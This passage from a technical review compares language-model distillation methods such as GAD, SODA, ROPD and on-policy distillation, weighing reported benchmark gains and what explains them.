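GAD, SODA and RARO all learn from a fixed set of expert responses. Other methods query the teacher throughout training. In on-policy distillation with teacher probabilities, the student writes a response and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position. This is close to DAgger, except that the teacher provides a full set of probabilities instead of a single action. Its successes, like Viano and colleagues' guarantee for OVI, are therefore evidence for querying the expert, not for adversarial imitation.

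Those successes can be large. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods using the same teacher, the same 4-billion-parameter student and the same mathematics problems. Averaged over four competition exams, the student scored 15.6% before training and the teacher scored 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses raised the student's score to 17.3%, and on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8%. The paper's own method, ROPD, raised it to 45.9% without using those probabilities. In ROPD, the teacher compares its responses with the student's, writes a list of criteria, and marks the student's responses against them.

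*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* contrasts GAD with OVD, a method in which the teacher scores each of the student's responses. The drawback of OVD is that the teacher has to run for as long as the student trains.

According to that 2026 paper, GAD avoids the expense by reusing stored responses, but then depends on how well it turns the critic's scores into policy updates. This step can go wrong in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation. If eight responses get almost the same score, the division magnifies tiny differences that may be noise.

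### Matching the teacher or practising on one's own text

Unlike in fine-tuning, a student in GAD trains on its own text and is rewarded for resembling the teacher. In a second experiment by Hong and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, every method trained on the student's own responses under the same reinforcement learning settings, and only the feedback differed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the student's score rose from 24.2% to 27.5% with GAD, 61.6% with OVD and 65.0% with ROPD. GAD made only one pass through about 17,000 problems, much less training than in its original experiment, so a longer run might narrow the gap. Even so, training a model on its own text achieves little without good feedback. RARO's comparison supports this, since the model trained with the reward based on the probability of the expert's answer also learned from its own reasoning, but scored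 2.2% on Countdown.

Close resemblance to the teacher doesn't explain the gains either. Ye and colleagues' fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than their GAD student did, yet scored lower. In Ma and colleagues' main run, the discriminator identified the teacher's response about 90% of the time, averaged over adversarial training. A perfect match would have reduced this to 50%. In Hong and colleagues' tests on a fixed set of AIME responses, ranking by the teacher's probabilities put a correct response above an incorrect one only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so moving towards those probabilities need not make a student more accurate.

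SODA's objective rewards the student for exaggerating the teacher's differences from the original student, rather than for matching the teacher. By Ma and colleagues' theorem, a perfect solution would multiply the fine-tuned student's probability for each response by (τ/π₀)^(1/β), where τ is the teacher's probability and π₀ is the original student's, and then rescale. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the teacher chooses one kind of response 60% of the time, the original student 40% and the fine-tuned student 50%, the perfect solution would choose it 99.97% of the time. One pass of training stops well short of that.

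SODA does need responses from the student being trained. When Chen and colleagues replaced the student's old responses with those of a different small model, the LMSYS score fell from 49.2 to 48.0 for Qwen and from 49.1 to 48.2 for Llama, a loss of more than half the gain over fine-tuning. But replacing them with newer responses by the same student, written partway through training, also lowered the scores. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the newer responses no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's. If the benefit came from correcting exposure bias, newer responses should have helped.

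These results suggest that the gains come mainly from feedback that distinguishes better from worse among the responses the student is likely to write. Resemblance to the teacher provides such feedback fairly well for chat but poorly for competition mathematics. The fine-tuning comparison with teacher probabilities can't show whether this explanation is right, because it changes the text, the divergence and the amount of information per token together. A better-controlled test for chat would be to train GAD's students on their own text with a reward that doesn't depend on the teacher, such as an existing model of human preferences, and have judges compare responses of equal length.
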